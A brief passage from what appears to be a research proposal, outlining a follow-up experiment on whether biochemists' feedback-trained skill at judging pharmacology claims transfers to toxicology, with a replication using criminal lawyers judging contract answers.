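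A second stage could test whether training transfers to a new field. Half of the biochemists would get feedback on another 200 pharmacology claims, and then all of them would judge claims from a field they had not practised judging, such as toxicology. The whole experiment would also need to be repeated with a different pair of fields, such as criminal lawyers judging answers about contracts, because biochemists may be unusually good or bad at noticing when a claim belongs to pharmacology rather than biochemistry.
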